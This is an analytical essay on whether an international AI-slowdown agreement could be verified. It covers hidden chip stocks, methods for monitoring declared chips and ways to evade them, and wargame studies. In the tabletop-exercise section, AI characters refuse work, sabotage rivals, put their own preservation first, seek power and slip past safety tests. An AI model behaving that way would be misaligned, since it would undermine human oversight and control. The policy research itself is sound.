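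The covert project in the scenario has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million worldwide. Half of the world's chips are doing AI research, so the project has 0.5% as much compute as openly conducted research. But if the search missed 1.5% of all chips, 3 million would be missing, six times as many as the project uses.

These figures are compatible, because chips that inspectors cannot find are not necessarily part of a covert project. Some will have broken, some will be in small clusters that nobody bothered to report, and some will be outside China. The share of chips that inspectors miss limits how large a covert project built from existing chips could be. Its likely size depends on how many of those chips a government could bring together, house and power without attracting attention.

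The next table compares the estimates, assuming a total of 200 million chips for each. The last column shows how long the hidden chips would need to match one year of research on the 100 million open ones, assuming, as Gan does, that research speeds up with the square root of compute.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Basis | Share of all chips | Share of chips in AI research | Years to match one open year |
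|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | Low end of the authors' range | 0.1% | 0.2% | 22 |
| 500,000 | The covert project in the scenario | 0.25% | 0.5% | 14 |
| 1.5 million | The authors' median, before allowing for detection | 0.75% | 1.5% | 8 |
| 2.8 million | High end of the range | 1.4% | 2.8% | 6 |
| 3 million | Every missing chip, if the search finds 98.5% | 1.5% | 3% | 6 |

"AI 2040: Plan A" calculates that a covert project would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. The table's rough method gives a similar answer for a project with 500,000 chips, but only about half that time for one with 3 million. The safety margin therefore depends heavily on whether a covert project would get most of the missing chips or only a small part of them.

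It also matters whether the percentages refer to China's chips or the world's. Alexander writes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under audit, but the supplement's range is a share of the world's compute. If China has about a tenth of the world's chips, as Epoch AI's recent estimate suggests, it has 20 million of the 200 million. Missing 1.5% of those would leave 300,000 hidden. But if inspectors found 98.5% of the world's chips and all the ones they missed were in China, 3 million would be hidden there, or 15% of the Chinese stock. An American negotiator should ask for the Chinese figure, because the worldwide figure could be high even if China had a large hidden programme.

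In *Plan A*, a blog post on questions for further research, Larsen (2026) says the authors had different intuitions about covert projects and are still very uncertain about them. He thinks more work could improve the estimates considerably.

### Whether a covert project would be worth trying

One branch of the scenario follows a secret Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam, a location that would presumably help hide its electricity use. To win, the project would have to stay undetected and progress fast enough. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of both at less than 10% and concludes that a government would not find the attempt worthwhile.

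A low chance of success is not enough to deter cheating, because a secret project can fail without being caught. If it is simply too slow, the cheater has wasted some chips but still enjoys the benefits of the agreement. With the payoffs from the first section (3 for a breakout, 2 for cooperation and 1 for a race), the cheater gains 1 by succeeding, loses 1 if caught, and loses almost nothing by failing unnoticed. Cheating is then a bad bet only if detection is more likely than success. If the chance of success is 8%, the chance of detection has to be above 8%, which looks achievable over a decade or more.

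A reader of Larsen's post objected that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so China would benefit from signing and cheating even if its covert project achieved nothing. But China would get the same slowdown by signing and complying, so the slowdown is more a reason to sign than a reason to cheat.

The objection is stronger when applied to what happens after detection. By then, the Chinese companies would have had several years to catch up, and a race starting in 2034 would suit China better than one starting in 2029. Suppose this raises the payoff of a cheater who is caught from 1 to 1.8. The cheater then loses only 0.2 by being caught, so detection must be five times as likely as success to deter cheating, or 40% when the chance of success is 8%. The plan would need a penalty for cheating beyond a return to racing.

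Leaked technology would make a covert project more dangerous. If a new algorithm made each chip ten times as productive, 500,000 hidden chips could do the work of 5 million, and the 14 years in the table would fall to about four and a half. Total research transparency makes this problem worse, since a covert project can use all the published research. The scenario therefore restricts algorithmic progress rather than the growth of declared chips.

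A stolen model could help even more. In the forecast without a slowdown, only two months separate AI that outperforms top human experts from superintelligence. If that forecast assumes about as much research compute as the 100 million chips above, a project with 500,000 chips and a stolen expert-level model would need about 28 months to reach superintelligence. AI 2040 gives this danger as one reason to keep weights secret. Another is that anyone with the weights can easily remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

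### Whether inspectors could tell what declared chips are doing

Finding the chips only helps if their owners cannot misuse them at the monitored sites. If China had 20 million declared chips and could secretly train a model on all of them at a tenth of the normal speed, it would have the equivalent of 2 million chips, four times as many as the covert project has in the scenario. If monitoring slowed training a thousandfold, it would have the equivalent of only 20,000.

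A published technical assessment of the scenario's verification plan, by an outsider who says they are not an expert, uses the same thousandfold target for slowing declared chips. At the low end of the scenario's range, hidden chips make up a thousandth of the world's total, so slowing declared chips further would achieve little. The assessment considers four methods for the case in which owners may run finished models but not train new ones, as in the initial halt.

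The first is to restrict communication between racks, the cabinets that hold the chips, so that the racks cannot easily exchange the updates that training requires. The MIRI draft also allows this. Engineers would remove the fast network that connects the racks and limit the remaining network to about 10 megabytes a second per rack. Sending a full update for a trillion-parameter model would then take more than a day.

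Developers have already found ways to train with much less communication, though. For one 72-billion-parameter model, each group of chips trained its own copy and exchanged heavily compressed updates every 30 steps. The assessment applies that model's figures to a trillion-parameter model and estimates that the limit would slow training by a factor of only about ten. The slowdown may be greater, because the smaller model used just 20 copies and a frontier data centre would need thousands, but there is too little published research on such training to know.

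Wiping each rack's memory regularly could close part of this gap. A rack that trains its own copy between exchanges has to store the changes somewhere, and a wipe would erase them. In an early test by the company Amodo Design, however, a provable wipe took about 24 hours and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched. One of the plan's developers replied that keeping storage drives outside the racks would avoid the leftover memory and might cut the time to about 43 minutes. If that works, frequent wipes and a limit on communication could together make secret training much harder without requiring the owner to reveal any secrets.

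With the third method, a device records everything that enters and leaves each rack, and a separate computer reruns a random sample of the jobs to see whether it gets the same results. The sample can be small. If inspectors rerun one job in a thousand, someone who runs 1,000 forbidden jobs has a 63% chance of being caught, and someone who runs 5,000 has more than a 99% chance. A training run split into jobs of limited size would need many more than 5,000 jobs.

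A matching result proves only that the owner ran the program it claims to have run. Inspectors must still determine whether that program was training a model. The plan's developer answered that inspectors would compare the program with an approved list of programs and model weights. Other researchers have proposed limiting the data and computing power that may go into any single answer, since a large training run would exceed those limits by a factor of a million or more. Inspectors could check those limits without reading the code.

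Rerunning jobs also creates a risk for the owner, because if the inspecting country supplies the computer, it might leak secrets. Limiting the computer's outside connection to a kilobit a second would protect the model, since copying a trillion parameters would take about 250 years. The limit would not protect an algorithm that fits on a page, or users' private conversations with the model. Under total research transparency, the algorithms would be public anyway. A government that rejected that part of the plan would still have secret algorithms to protect, and might refuse the inspections too.

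The last method uses zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that let an owner show that it ran an approved program without revealing the details. In the assessor's small-scale experiments, proving one step took over a million times as long as running it. But random sampling helps here too, because an owner that devoted 0.1% of its compute to proofs could still prove one output in a billion. The assessor first estimated that a cheater could smuggle out a few gigabytes of data before being caught, but raised the figure to tens of terabytes after finding a mistake. Specialists whom the plan's developer consulted thought the proofs would need several orders of magnitude more compute, which the assessor disputes. Past zero-knowledge proof systems have also contained flaws that let people prove false statements undetected.

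None of the four methods is ready to support the agreement on its own. The first two look most promising for rival governments because they need little trust, but the thousandfold slowdown depends on engineering that nobody has yet demonstrated at scale.

Even with good equipment, officials would have to interpret the evidence. One critic, who considers the plan unusually rigorous about things that can be counted, points out that somebody must still decide whether an anomaly is an accounting error or part of a covert project, and whether a company's argument for the safety of a new model is sound. Shared access to the data centres helps, because neither government has to take the other's word for what the monitors recorded. Public research would also let outside scientists challenge a convenient conclusion. But the two governments could still disagree about why chips are missing, particularly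 if admitting that the other had cheated would force one of them to end a profitable agreement.

### Better algorithms and a growing stock of chips

A more fundamental objection is that the plan regulates the wrong thing. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement predicted that researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Finding nearly all the large clusters would then be of little use. The human brain is evidence that such algorithms are possible. By one common estimate, it performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly as many as one H100, so a covert project with 500,000 H100s would have the raw computing power of about half a million brains.

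The commenter wanted governments to restrict the spread of AI research, as they do with nuclear weapons research, and to give security clearances to the few people allowed to see it. Kokotajlo replied that this would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, in addition to the usual costs of restricting speech. He was open to the idea if there were political will for it. Another participant raised a problem with the proposal itself, which was that if American and Chinese officials oversaw each other's secret research, both governments would learn of any dangerously efficient algorithm. Each could then run it on a small hidden cluster, and the agreement would hold only if both feared the technology enough not to run it.

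The objection is weaker if most algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. A third commenter put that share at about 90%. If so, a small group would struggle to make the necessary discoveries, and regulators could slow those discoveries by controlling experiments at the whitesites. The remaining 10% could still include a crucial idea. Alexander accepts that an agreement between governments that don't trust each other becomes impossible once university-grade hardware is enough to train dangerous AI, and sees this as another reason to finish within a few decades.

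The same trend could strengthen the complaint that Plan A amounts to a "global panopticon". On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares critics who say this to technology executives who told a Washington insider that an ordinary regulatory framework would require a world dictatorship. Tracking chips in a few thousand large buildings is much less intrusive than watching everyone's computer. But as dangerous clusters get smaller, inspectors have to search more places, and Alexander concedes that stopping the trend entirely could require measures that look authoritarian.

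Some critics, including the researcher Tom Davidson, object to letting declared chips multiply because this adds to the computing power available for an AI race if the agreement collapses. Plan A's answer is mutually assured compute destruction. Each country builds its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, so China's are in Canada and America's are in Mongolia. If the deal breaks down, the United States and Canada move to take the Chinese centres, and China destroys its chips to keep them out of American hands. The United States does the same with its chips in Mongolia when China moves to take them, and neither country is left with the hardware for a quick race.

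This arrangement could fail in several ways. A government that planned to leave the agreement could first secretly copy its best models home, or try to disable the destruction mechanism in its rival's data centres. Each side would also have reason to strike early in a crisis if it thought it could capture the other's chips intact. The arrangement covers only the new data centres, so the chips already in each country when the deal began would need another safeguard.

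Larsen argues in a supplement that building more data centres is a good idea only if fast scaling brings large benefits (for instance, because covert projects are a serious threat), verification is reliable, and the chips can be reliably destroyed. Reliable verification depends on monitoring methods that are still in development, and nobody has tried anything like the required chip destruction.

A variant of the plan would need less from both. Governments would severely limit the supply of chips and accept that algorithms would go on improving, though more slowly because researchers would have less compute for experiments. One commenter on the scenario estimated that this could gain 15 to 30 years by itself. Far fewer chips would be available for rapid AI development if the agreement collapsed, and inspectors could enforce the limits more easily. But any hidden chips would make up a larger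 share of the world's total, and a covert project would benefit from every published improvement in algorithms. The choice between the two versions therefore depends on whether an undetected covert project is more likely than a public collapse of the agreement. The scenario's figures, under 10% for a successful covert project and about 48% for failure within ten years, seem to favour the variant with fewer chips.

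## Intelligence Rising: what facilitators saw in 43 games

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI. Its players decide whether to keep an agreement, and few have managed to keep one, whereas in *AI 2040* the AI Futures Project decided that both governments would keep theirs. Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge conceived the game after a three-person role-play in 2017 that, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, "did not end well". *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports what three facilitators learned from running 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Those games involved a lot of racing and bargaining but hardly any inspection, so they are better evidence about whether rivals will sign an agreement than about whether inspectors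 could protect one.

### How a game runs

Four teams normally play the American and Chinese governments, an American technology company (Alphabet or Microsoft) and a Chinese one (Tencent or Baidu). Each turn represents two years. CSER says a typical game lasts about four hours and covers ten to fourteen years of game time.

The teams negotiate at the start of each turn. Each then commits to two policy actions and assigns its AI researchers to projects, without knowing what the others have chosen. A policy action can be anything the players think of, from offering visas to blockading Taiwan, and it draws on the team's budget or on its soft, hard or cyber power. According to the players' briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, at least one action must be public. A team can keep the other action and its research secret, in which case the facilitator tells only that team what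 happened.

Dice rolls decide most actions, and each 5 or 6 is a success. An action that needs only one success works 33% of the time with one die and 70% of the time with three. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early version in which a team rolled one die for each unit of research talent it put into a project. Research follows a technology tree, in which early discoveries unlock later ones. At the top is radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. It is either a single goal-driven AGI or a broad collection of specialised AI services.

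New technologies also cause problems such as disinformation and unemployment, which lower a global stability score if nobody deals with them. In one typical case, the score starts at 7 out of 10 and falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Everyone loses if the score reaches 0 or if a team deploys transformative AI without enough safety measures. A team wins by deploying transformative AI safely, or by holding a three-point lead in budget or in one of the three powers for a full turn.

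A dice roll usually determines whether a deployed system is safe. Several teams often deploy in the last turn. Each team rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. Three systems that each had an 80% chance of being safe would all be safe only 51% of the time. RAND's model, by contrast, assumes that a second racer adds no danger.

### How players make agreements and break them

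Players can agree to anything, and no rule makes them keep their word. When they sign a treaty, the facilitator can use an optional rule called the defection check and secretly ask each party whether it will comply or try to cheat. The facilitator also tells them how easy cheating would be, based on how much effort the players put into verification. This is close to the prisoner's dilemma in the first section, with the facilitator choosing the probability of detection.

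The published rules include no inspectors or chip registry. They combine researchers, data and compute into a single score for research capacity, so there would be no chips for a registry to count. The designers did create a separate mechanism for compute after a participant asked for one. Players could propose inspections as a policy action, but the facilitator would have to decide on the spot what the inspectors could see.

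The players of one online game later published accounts of a treaty that collapsed. The American team spent six years of game time persuading China, Alphabet and Tencent to stop most research into new capabilities. Each government was supposed to police its own company, without outside oversight, and companies that no player controlled continued their research. China had promised not to hack the others, but its player left that clause out of a redraft, and the American player signed the new version in a hurry without noticing.

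China's cyber power then grew until China was close to winning. In response, the American team agreed to ignore Alphabet's forbidden research into cyberweapons, and Alphabet used the opportunity to pursue AGI. Everyone found out immediately, because Alphabet's player hadn't understood how to do research in secret. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters, the United States retaliated with nuclear weapons, and a Chinese-led coalition ended up in control. If Alphabet had hidden its work, the treaty would have given the other teams no way to discover it.

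### How recollections became findings

A preprint of the study, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), came out about four months before the journal version. Of the three facilitators, Avin ran 20 games, James Fox ran 19, and Ross Gruetzemacher ran 15. Some games had more than one facilitator.

Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be very concerned about AI risk. Existing groups arranged the other 38, including seven university courses, seven think tanks or NGOs, six student groups and four AI companies. The list of groups has no category for governments. Britain hosted 21 games, the United States seven and China none. In at least ten games, most players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 most were training to do so.

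After each game, facilitators were supposed to fill in a form describing the main events and rating the importance of eleven themes, one of which was agreements between states or companies. They did so for 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated, gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms to refresh their memory. Each facilitator then listed lessons for policymakers, recurring patterns, and ways their own views had changed. They then met to sort these answers into named groups.

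This procedure produced twelve groups of recurring patterns, but nobody counted how often each pattern occurred across the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly describe frequency with terms such as "common", "usually" and "in quite a few games". They give no totals for treaties signed, inspection schemes tried or violations discovered.

### Racing, theft and the supply of chips

When research was public, the technology companies almost always raced. In most games, governments joined in by funding or otherwise backing their companies. In a large minority, governments competed directly, often by nationalising a company or partnering with one. The companies told governments that safety was important, then cut corners near the end.

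No team ever delayed deploying transformative AI because of an immediate safety concern, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game and many players knew a lot about AI risk. Facilitators also say that pausing development before anyone reached transformative AI often led to better outcomes. The two findings are consistent if players find it easier to stop before anyone has a system ready to deploy. There is little evidence from these games that a treaty would work if it relied on the leading developer to delay deployment once its system was ready.

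In most games, players also behaved well in public while using secret actions to do what they condemned in others. In one example from the study, Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing AI capabilities before the safety research is complete, then does the forbidden work in secret. American companies deceived their own government much more often than Chinese companies did, and the Chinese government and its company often acted as a single team. Two-country models leave out companies deceiving their own governments. If real companies behave like this, an American president could sign a treaty in good faith while American companies secretly violate it.

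Theft of AI models or algorithms was among the most frequent events in the games, and it often surprised its victims late in the game. It mattered most when one side led in AI research and the other in cyber power, because a successful theft could wipe out the research lead in a single turn. In reality, a chip limit might slow a thief, since a stolen model still needs hardware to run, but the games reduced research capacity to a single score, so players had no simple way to test this.

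In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. A few games involved nuclear weapons. Military conflict never improved the ending, partly because it destroyed data centres and safety research and encouraged the survivors to rush.

Computing power became a source of conflict in most games. In around a third of the most recent ones, it was the main reason for China's moves against Taiwan, which led to an invasion and the seizure of TSMC's chip factories. This set American companies back and sometimes helped China, if it could restart the factories. Disruptions to the chip supply tended to slow AI progress without stopping it, and they increased mistrust. An agreement that relies on monitoring Taiwan's factories would therefore depend on a place that its members have reason to fight over. The games are poor evidence of how much a negotiated cap on chips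 would slow AI, because facilitators had to use their own judgment to decide how many chips a blockade removed and how that affected research.

### When agreements formed

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or jointly develop transformative AI. When the facilitators used the defection check, at least one party usually cheated, typically one with a lot of research capacity.

Races often led to negotiations near the end of the game, but the two governments usually failed to agree on terms. Hurried agreements often ended in cyberattacks or fighting in the closing minutes. The facilitators thought players did best when they recognised the danger early, built trust over several years and then negotiated a treaty.

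Avin and colleagues had noticed something similar in a small number of earlier games. Agreements were easier to reach when cooperation started early and expanded, when players were inclined to cooperate anyway, or when they recognised a common threat, such as an unsafe technology nearing completion. Governments may therefore become most willing to sign an agreement when little time remains to work out the details.

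The game may exaggerate how badly late agreements fail. Players know the session will end after a few turns, so they are tempted to cheat in the last round. Real governments would face that temptation only if they could see AGI coming.

The game holds an American election every two turns, and a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted existing agreements. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note, however, that even American players are bad at switching between presidents of different parties, so the pattern may reflect players' expectations more than how an administration would behave.

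The facilitators also came to believe that a good outcome often requires a promise that whoever wins the race will respect the loser's independence. If the losing side expects to lose its independence, it has a strong reason to attack first. But the winner could break the promise once it had a decisive advantage. The facilitators suggest building safeguards into the AI systems and letting outsiders check that developers have included them. This would require unprecedented cooperation on very sensitive technology. A compute registry would not help much, since the promise concerns how the winner uses its power.

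### How little the games tested verification

Verification played little part in the games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that teams rarely made audits of AI developers a priority, and they describe no game in which inspectors caught or missed a cheater. The rules mention verification only in the defection check. The study does not record how often facilitators used this check, how difficult they made cheating, or what happened to cheaters afterwards.

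It is therefore impossible to tell whether stronger verification led to fewer violations. To find out, a facilitator would need to give similar groups the same treaty, tell some groups that inspectors would probably catch a cheater and others that they probably would not, and compare the groups' choices. Frequent cheating also does not show that most players were untrustworthy. If four parties each independently had an 80% chance of complying, at least one would cheat 59% of the time.

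The study recommends binding agreements with robust technical verification, which it says offer the best chance of a good outcome. This goes further than the evidence, because the facilitators saw what happens when verification is weak or absent but little of what happens when it is strong. Still, it is a reasonable opinion from people who have watched many informal promises fail.

The facilitators have more experience of cooperation in general. Sharing safety research, coordinating regulation and pausing development were associated with better endings. Even here, the facilitators decided much of what followed from each action, so if they believed that cooperation makes AI safer, their rulings would tend to reward players who cooperated.

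### How much the rules and players shaped the results

The designers wanted both to teach people about the risks of advanced AI and to explore possible futures, and they built several of the lessons into the rules.

| What the facilitators saw | Rule that encourages it |
|---|---|
| Companies race towards transformative AI | Deploying it safely wins the game |
| Governments react too slowly | Companies pull ahead and cause problems unless governments act early |
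| Cyber power often decides the ending | A lasting three-point lead in cyber power wins the game |
| Elections disrupt American strategy | The United States holds an election every two turns, decided partly by dice |
| Treaty members cheat | The facilitator may ask each member in secret whether it wants to |

A team that holds back can still win later, but the rules award no victory for keeping a treaty, even a stable one that prevents transformative AI. The rules also treat being beaten and being destroyed alike, since neither is a win. Aarne and Petrie's model makes the same simplification by scoring both at 0. A team about to lose can therefore gamble on an unsafe system at almost any odds. In the online game, an American player realised too late that a Chinese victory would have been better than everyone losing, and afterwards asked for a version that the players could win by cooperating.

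Other findings depend less on the rules. No rule required every team to reject the offer to delay deployment, or American companies to deceive their government more often than Chinese companies deceived theirs. These patterns could still come from the players' assumptions about the people they were portraying, or from a wish for an exciting finish.

The players may have been more cooperative than real officials because many of them were already worried about AI. The person playing China in the online game expected the others to be cooperative and planned to exploit it. But the players also had nothing real to lose, which may have made them less cooperative. The participants, who were mostly European and American, also tended to portray China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, but their portrayal is weak evidence about the Chinese government.

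The facilitators helped design the game, ran it, judged its outcomes and then wrote the study. They acknowledge this and add that they regularly compared notes, so their agreement does not count as three independent observations. Memory is also a problem, because some of the games were almost four years old by the time the study ended, and dramatic betrayals are presumably easier to remember than treaties that worked without incident.

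The age of the games also matters, because 27 of the 43 took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and none of the players had seen the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. The designers deliberately made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, but later found their timeline surprisingly accurate. Earlier players often spent the first turns on data privacy, disinformation and bias. People who have used more recent systems might take the larger dangers seriously from the start, which would leave more time to negotiate. They might also be more convinced that winning the race is worth the risk.

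### Later reports from the team

In 2023, the team added a "policy tree", a menu of policies based on research into how governments could regulate frontier AI. It might have encouraged more players to try inspections, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded the games that used it.

The team's latest public account of the games appears to be a March 2025 interview with Gruetzemacher in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). By then, the companies in the game could include OpenAI and DeepSeek, and a full session took four to five hours. Gruetzemacher said that race conditions remained very sensitive to changes of power in the United States, and he wanted members of the Trump administration to play. The interview contains no new counts and no results about verification. CSER promises publications based on surveys of players before and after the game. The surveys are meant to evaluate the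 exercise and its effect on participants, so they may provide little evidence about whether inspections would make an agreement last.

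## Tabletop exercises by the AI Futures Project and RAND

The Intelligence Rising facilitators rarely saw the two governments agree to slow down, and they did not examine whether it matters which government asks first. It seems to have mattered a great deal in two games run by the AI Futures Project. In one game, a worried and competent American government sought a pause and got it. In the other, China held similar views but failed to get a pause, and the AI systems ended up in control.

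### Which government asks for a pause

One participant in both games published a short account of them. People played governments, AI companies, the AI safety community and the AI systems themselves. The first game's premise resembled the Plan A scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends. The US executive was much more worried about AI, and much more capable, than the players expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

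In the second game, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable. Everyone else behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality, and China never got the pause it wanted.

The participant explains the results by what each side could fall back on if talks failed. In the first game, without a deal, the United States would win the race but accept some risk of an AI takeover, while China would lose. China therefore had reason to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. It could not get economic partners such as Brazil to back a counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the second game, China had nothing to offer a leading country that did not care about takeover risk.

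Aarne and Petrie's payoffs (1 for an agreement, 1.5 for winning the race, 0 for losing or a catastrophe) make this argument more exact. Suppose its advantage in compute gives the US a 90% chance of winning if nobody loses control of AI. The value of racing then depends on how likely each government thinks an AI takeover is.

| Government's estimate of takeover risk | Value of racing to the US | Value of racing to China |
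|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| 5% | 1.28 | 0.14 |

China prefers the agreement in both rows, so the outcome depends almost entirely on how high the US government thinks the risk is. It would sign if it put the risk at 50%, but would rather race if it put the risk at 5%.

A worried China could try to change the American calculation by persuading Washington that the risk is above 26%, or by offering concessions that make the agreement worth more than 1.28 to the United States. It could also try to close the compute gap, since an American government that puts the risk at 5% would sign if its chance of winning fell below 70%. But the second game began only about nine months before superintelligence. Even if China's stock of AI compute, which Epoch AI estimates at about a seventh of the American stock, doubled every nine months while the American stock stopped growing, China would need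 about two years to catch up.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought China could have played more boldly, especially by pushing for a deal early. He agreed that its position was difficult and wanted to run the game again to see whether China could win.

China's most obvious means of pressure is Taiwan. In *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, a November 2024 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the journalist Robert Wright argues that US export controls have made a threat to Taiwan more credible. When both countries bought advanced chips from TSMC, a war that wrecked its factories would have cut off supply to both. Now that China can no longer buy the best chips, it has less to lose from such a war. It would still face sanctions and the other harms of a war, but the threat might bring the American chance of winning below 70%. The threat might also start the war that an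 agreement is supposed to prevent.

Missiles destroyed data centres at one point in the "Optimal China" game, which removed much of the world's compute and made Taiwan more important. Suppose Taiwan's factories normally add 5% to the world's stock of AI chips each month. If strikes destroy 80% of the stock, a month's production equals 25% of what is left. A register of existing chips would quickly become less useful after such an attack, and control of the factories would matter much more.

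Two games cannot show how much it matters who makes the proposal. Different people may have played the main roles, and the person playing the AI systems drew their goals at random. In the second game the AI was very power-seeking, although it respected some ethical limits, and with a luckier draw humanity might have had a good ending without any agreement. The comparison also doesn't address the hardest political question, which is whether Washington would accept such a deal. The first game assumed a US government that wanted a pause, while Friedman argues that Washington would find a deal like Plan A unacceptable.

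### Other games in the series

Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast, played an earlier version of the game at a conference in Berkeley in November 2024. The session lasted four hours and covered 2027, during which AI went from doing ordinary office work to surpassing humans. OpenAI led, and China was close behind, possibly because it had stolen the technology. Labenz played the safety teams, the public and the press.

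The AI systems passed the safety teams' tests, but nobody could explain some of their strange behaviour. Labenz demanded limits on the speed of development. The OpenAI player refused because China would overtake the company, so some of the safety staff resigned and alerted Congress, which formed a committee that achieved little. The Chinese government then realised that it would soon have no options left, and China and the United States went to war over Taiwan. The US president eventually handed control of the military to the AI, which won the war. China accepted a peace that let it save face, although it still had nuclear weapons. The players learned only afterwards that the AI had been benign throughout.

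Labenz does not mention any attempt by the two governments to negotiate before the fighting. In his account, the safety teams wanted to slow down one company, and the company responded with an argument about China. This shows how a proposal for restraint can fail inside one country because of a rival country, before that country receives it.

When something important was uncertain, the players estimated how likely each outcome was, and a facilitator rolled dice using the average of their estimates. They put the American chance of winning the war at roughly even. This is a reasonable way to keep a game moving, but it makes the results depend on what the players already believe. If a game used this method to decide whether inspectors found a hidden data centre, the result would depend on how much the players trusted inspections.

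Later games kept much of this design. The AI researcher Steven Adler played the AI in one. He reported in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (June 2025) that about a dozen people took part and that each 30-minute round represented a few months. AI abilities advanced at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. A dice roll gave Adler's character values that were not evil, except that it would choose its own preservation over doing right by humanity.

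In these games, a player acts for the AI systems, whose choices two-country models leave out. In one game, every AI was misaligned, and they all refused to build a superintelligence because they did not expect to be able to control it. In another, the American AI refused to work on new capabilities until people it trusted were running the AI companies, though it was willing to sabotage China's progress in the meantime. Both refusals caused delays that no government had negotiated. In "Optimal China", the AI used conflicts between humans to gain influence, and the companies' safety tests missed its power-seeking because they were mostly designed to detect flagrant misconduct. Once every leader depends on AI advisers, a misaligned adviser could help start an agreement or wreck one. It is hard to estimate how often either would happen from games in which people play the superintelligent systems.

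The facilitator also has to judge plans that nobody anticipated. A player who commented on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a LessWrong post by a game designer, said that an AI Futures game had lasted more than six hours. The player wanted accurate responses to creative strategies but felt that the game master had time only for quick, improvised rulings. A plan to inspect a rival's data centres would suffer from such rulings, because its success depends on technical details that few facilitators could work out in a minute.

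### RAND's Day After exercises

RAND's exercises are shorter and more uniform. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), one of several RAND reports with that title, describes the method in full. Ten to 16 players act as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. The players work out what the crisis means, discuss options that their fictional staff have prepared, and recommend a course of action. In the second turn, the crisis worsens or changes unexpectedly, and they reconsider. The exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation.

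Notetakers record which questions the players' decisions depended on, what capabilities they wished the government had, and what plans they wanted ready in advance. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario. According to Girven, a RAND researcher, the team had run 52 exercises with nine scenarios by October 2025, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes what may be the largest published set, in which 119 people took part in ten exercises about an AI-designed virus.

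All the players in RAND's exercises represent the US government, and RAND writes both turns beforehand. If the players recommend an approach to Beijing in the first turn, no Chinese player answers it in the second. The exercises can therefore show when officials would want an agreement, but not whether they could get or keep one. The design suits RAND's purpose, which is to find gaps in American preparations.

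### Two Moonshots and the case for an entente

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The scenario opens with US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on achieving AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support. Girven describes the players in RAND's exercises as policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. At the usual group size, six runs would have had 60 to 96 places for players in total.

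The players had to decide whether to speed up American development, obstruct China's, or seek some accommodation. Many favoured investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and some suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Players who saw falling behind China as a greater threat than AI wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an entente, or friendly understanding, with China.

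The dispute over payoffs in the two-country games also arose here, within one government. People who received the same briefing could disagree about whether they were in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, so American policy might depend on which officials made the decision. A Chinese negotiator would have to consider whether the next group of American officials would keep a promise made by the current group.

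The players also saw that they had to judge whether the technical claims were true, namely that China could reach AGI in a year and that the American company had already done so. Girven lists credible technical verification among the main needs to emerge from the six runs. This means verifying a capability, whereas a treaty inspector would verify restraint, but a mistake about capability can also prevent a treaty.

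Suppose that officials put the risk of catastrophe in a race at 20% and keep the payoffs used above. If they accept the company's claim and think it gives the United States a 95% chance of winning, racing is worth 1.14 to them, so they reject an agreement worth 1. If they think there is only a 60% chance that the claim is true, and that a false claim would leave the race even, their chance of winning falls to 77%. Racing is then worth 0.92, and they sign. The company has a reason to exaggerate because it is asking for money, so an independent test of its system could determine whether the government negotiates with China.

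### When officials do not know whom to blame

RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario is closer to the problem of an uncertain violation. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water systems and power supplies kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and are spreading around the world.

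Smith and colleagues ran the exercise four times in 2025 with a total of 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. In every run, the players discussed who the most likely attacker was, because their responses depended on it. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China while working closely with it.

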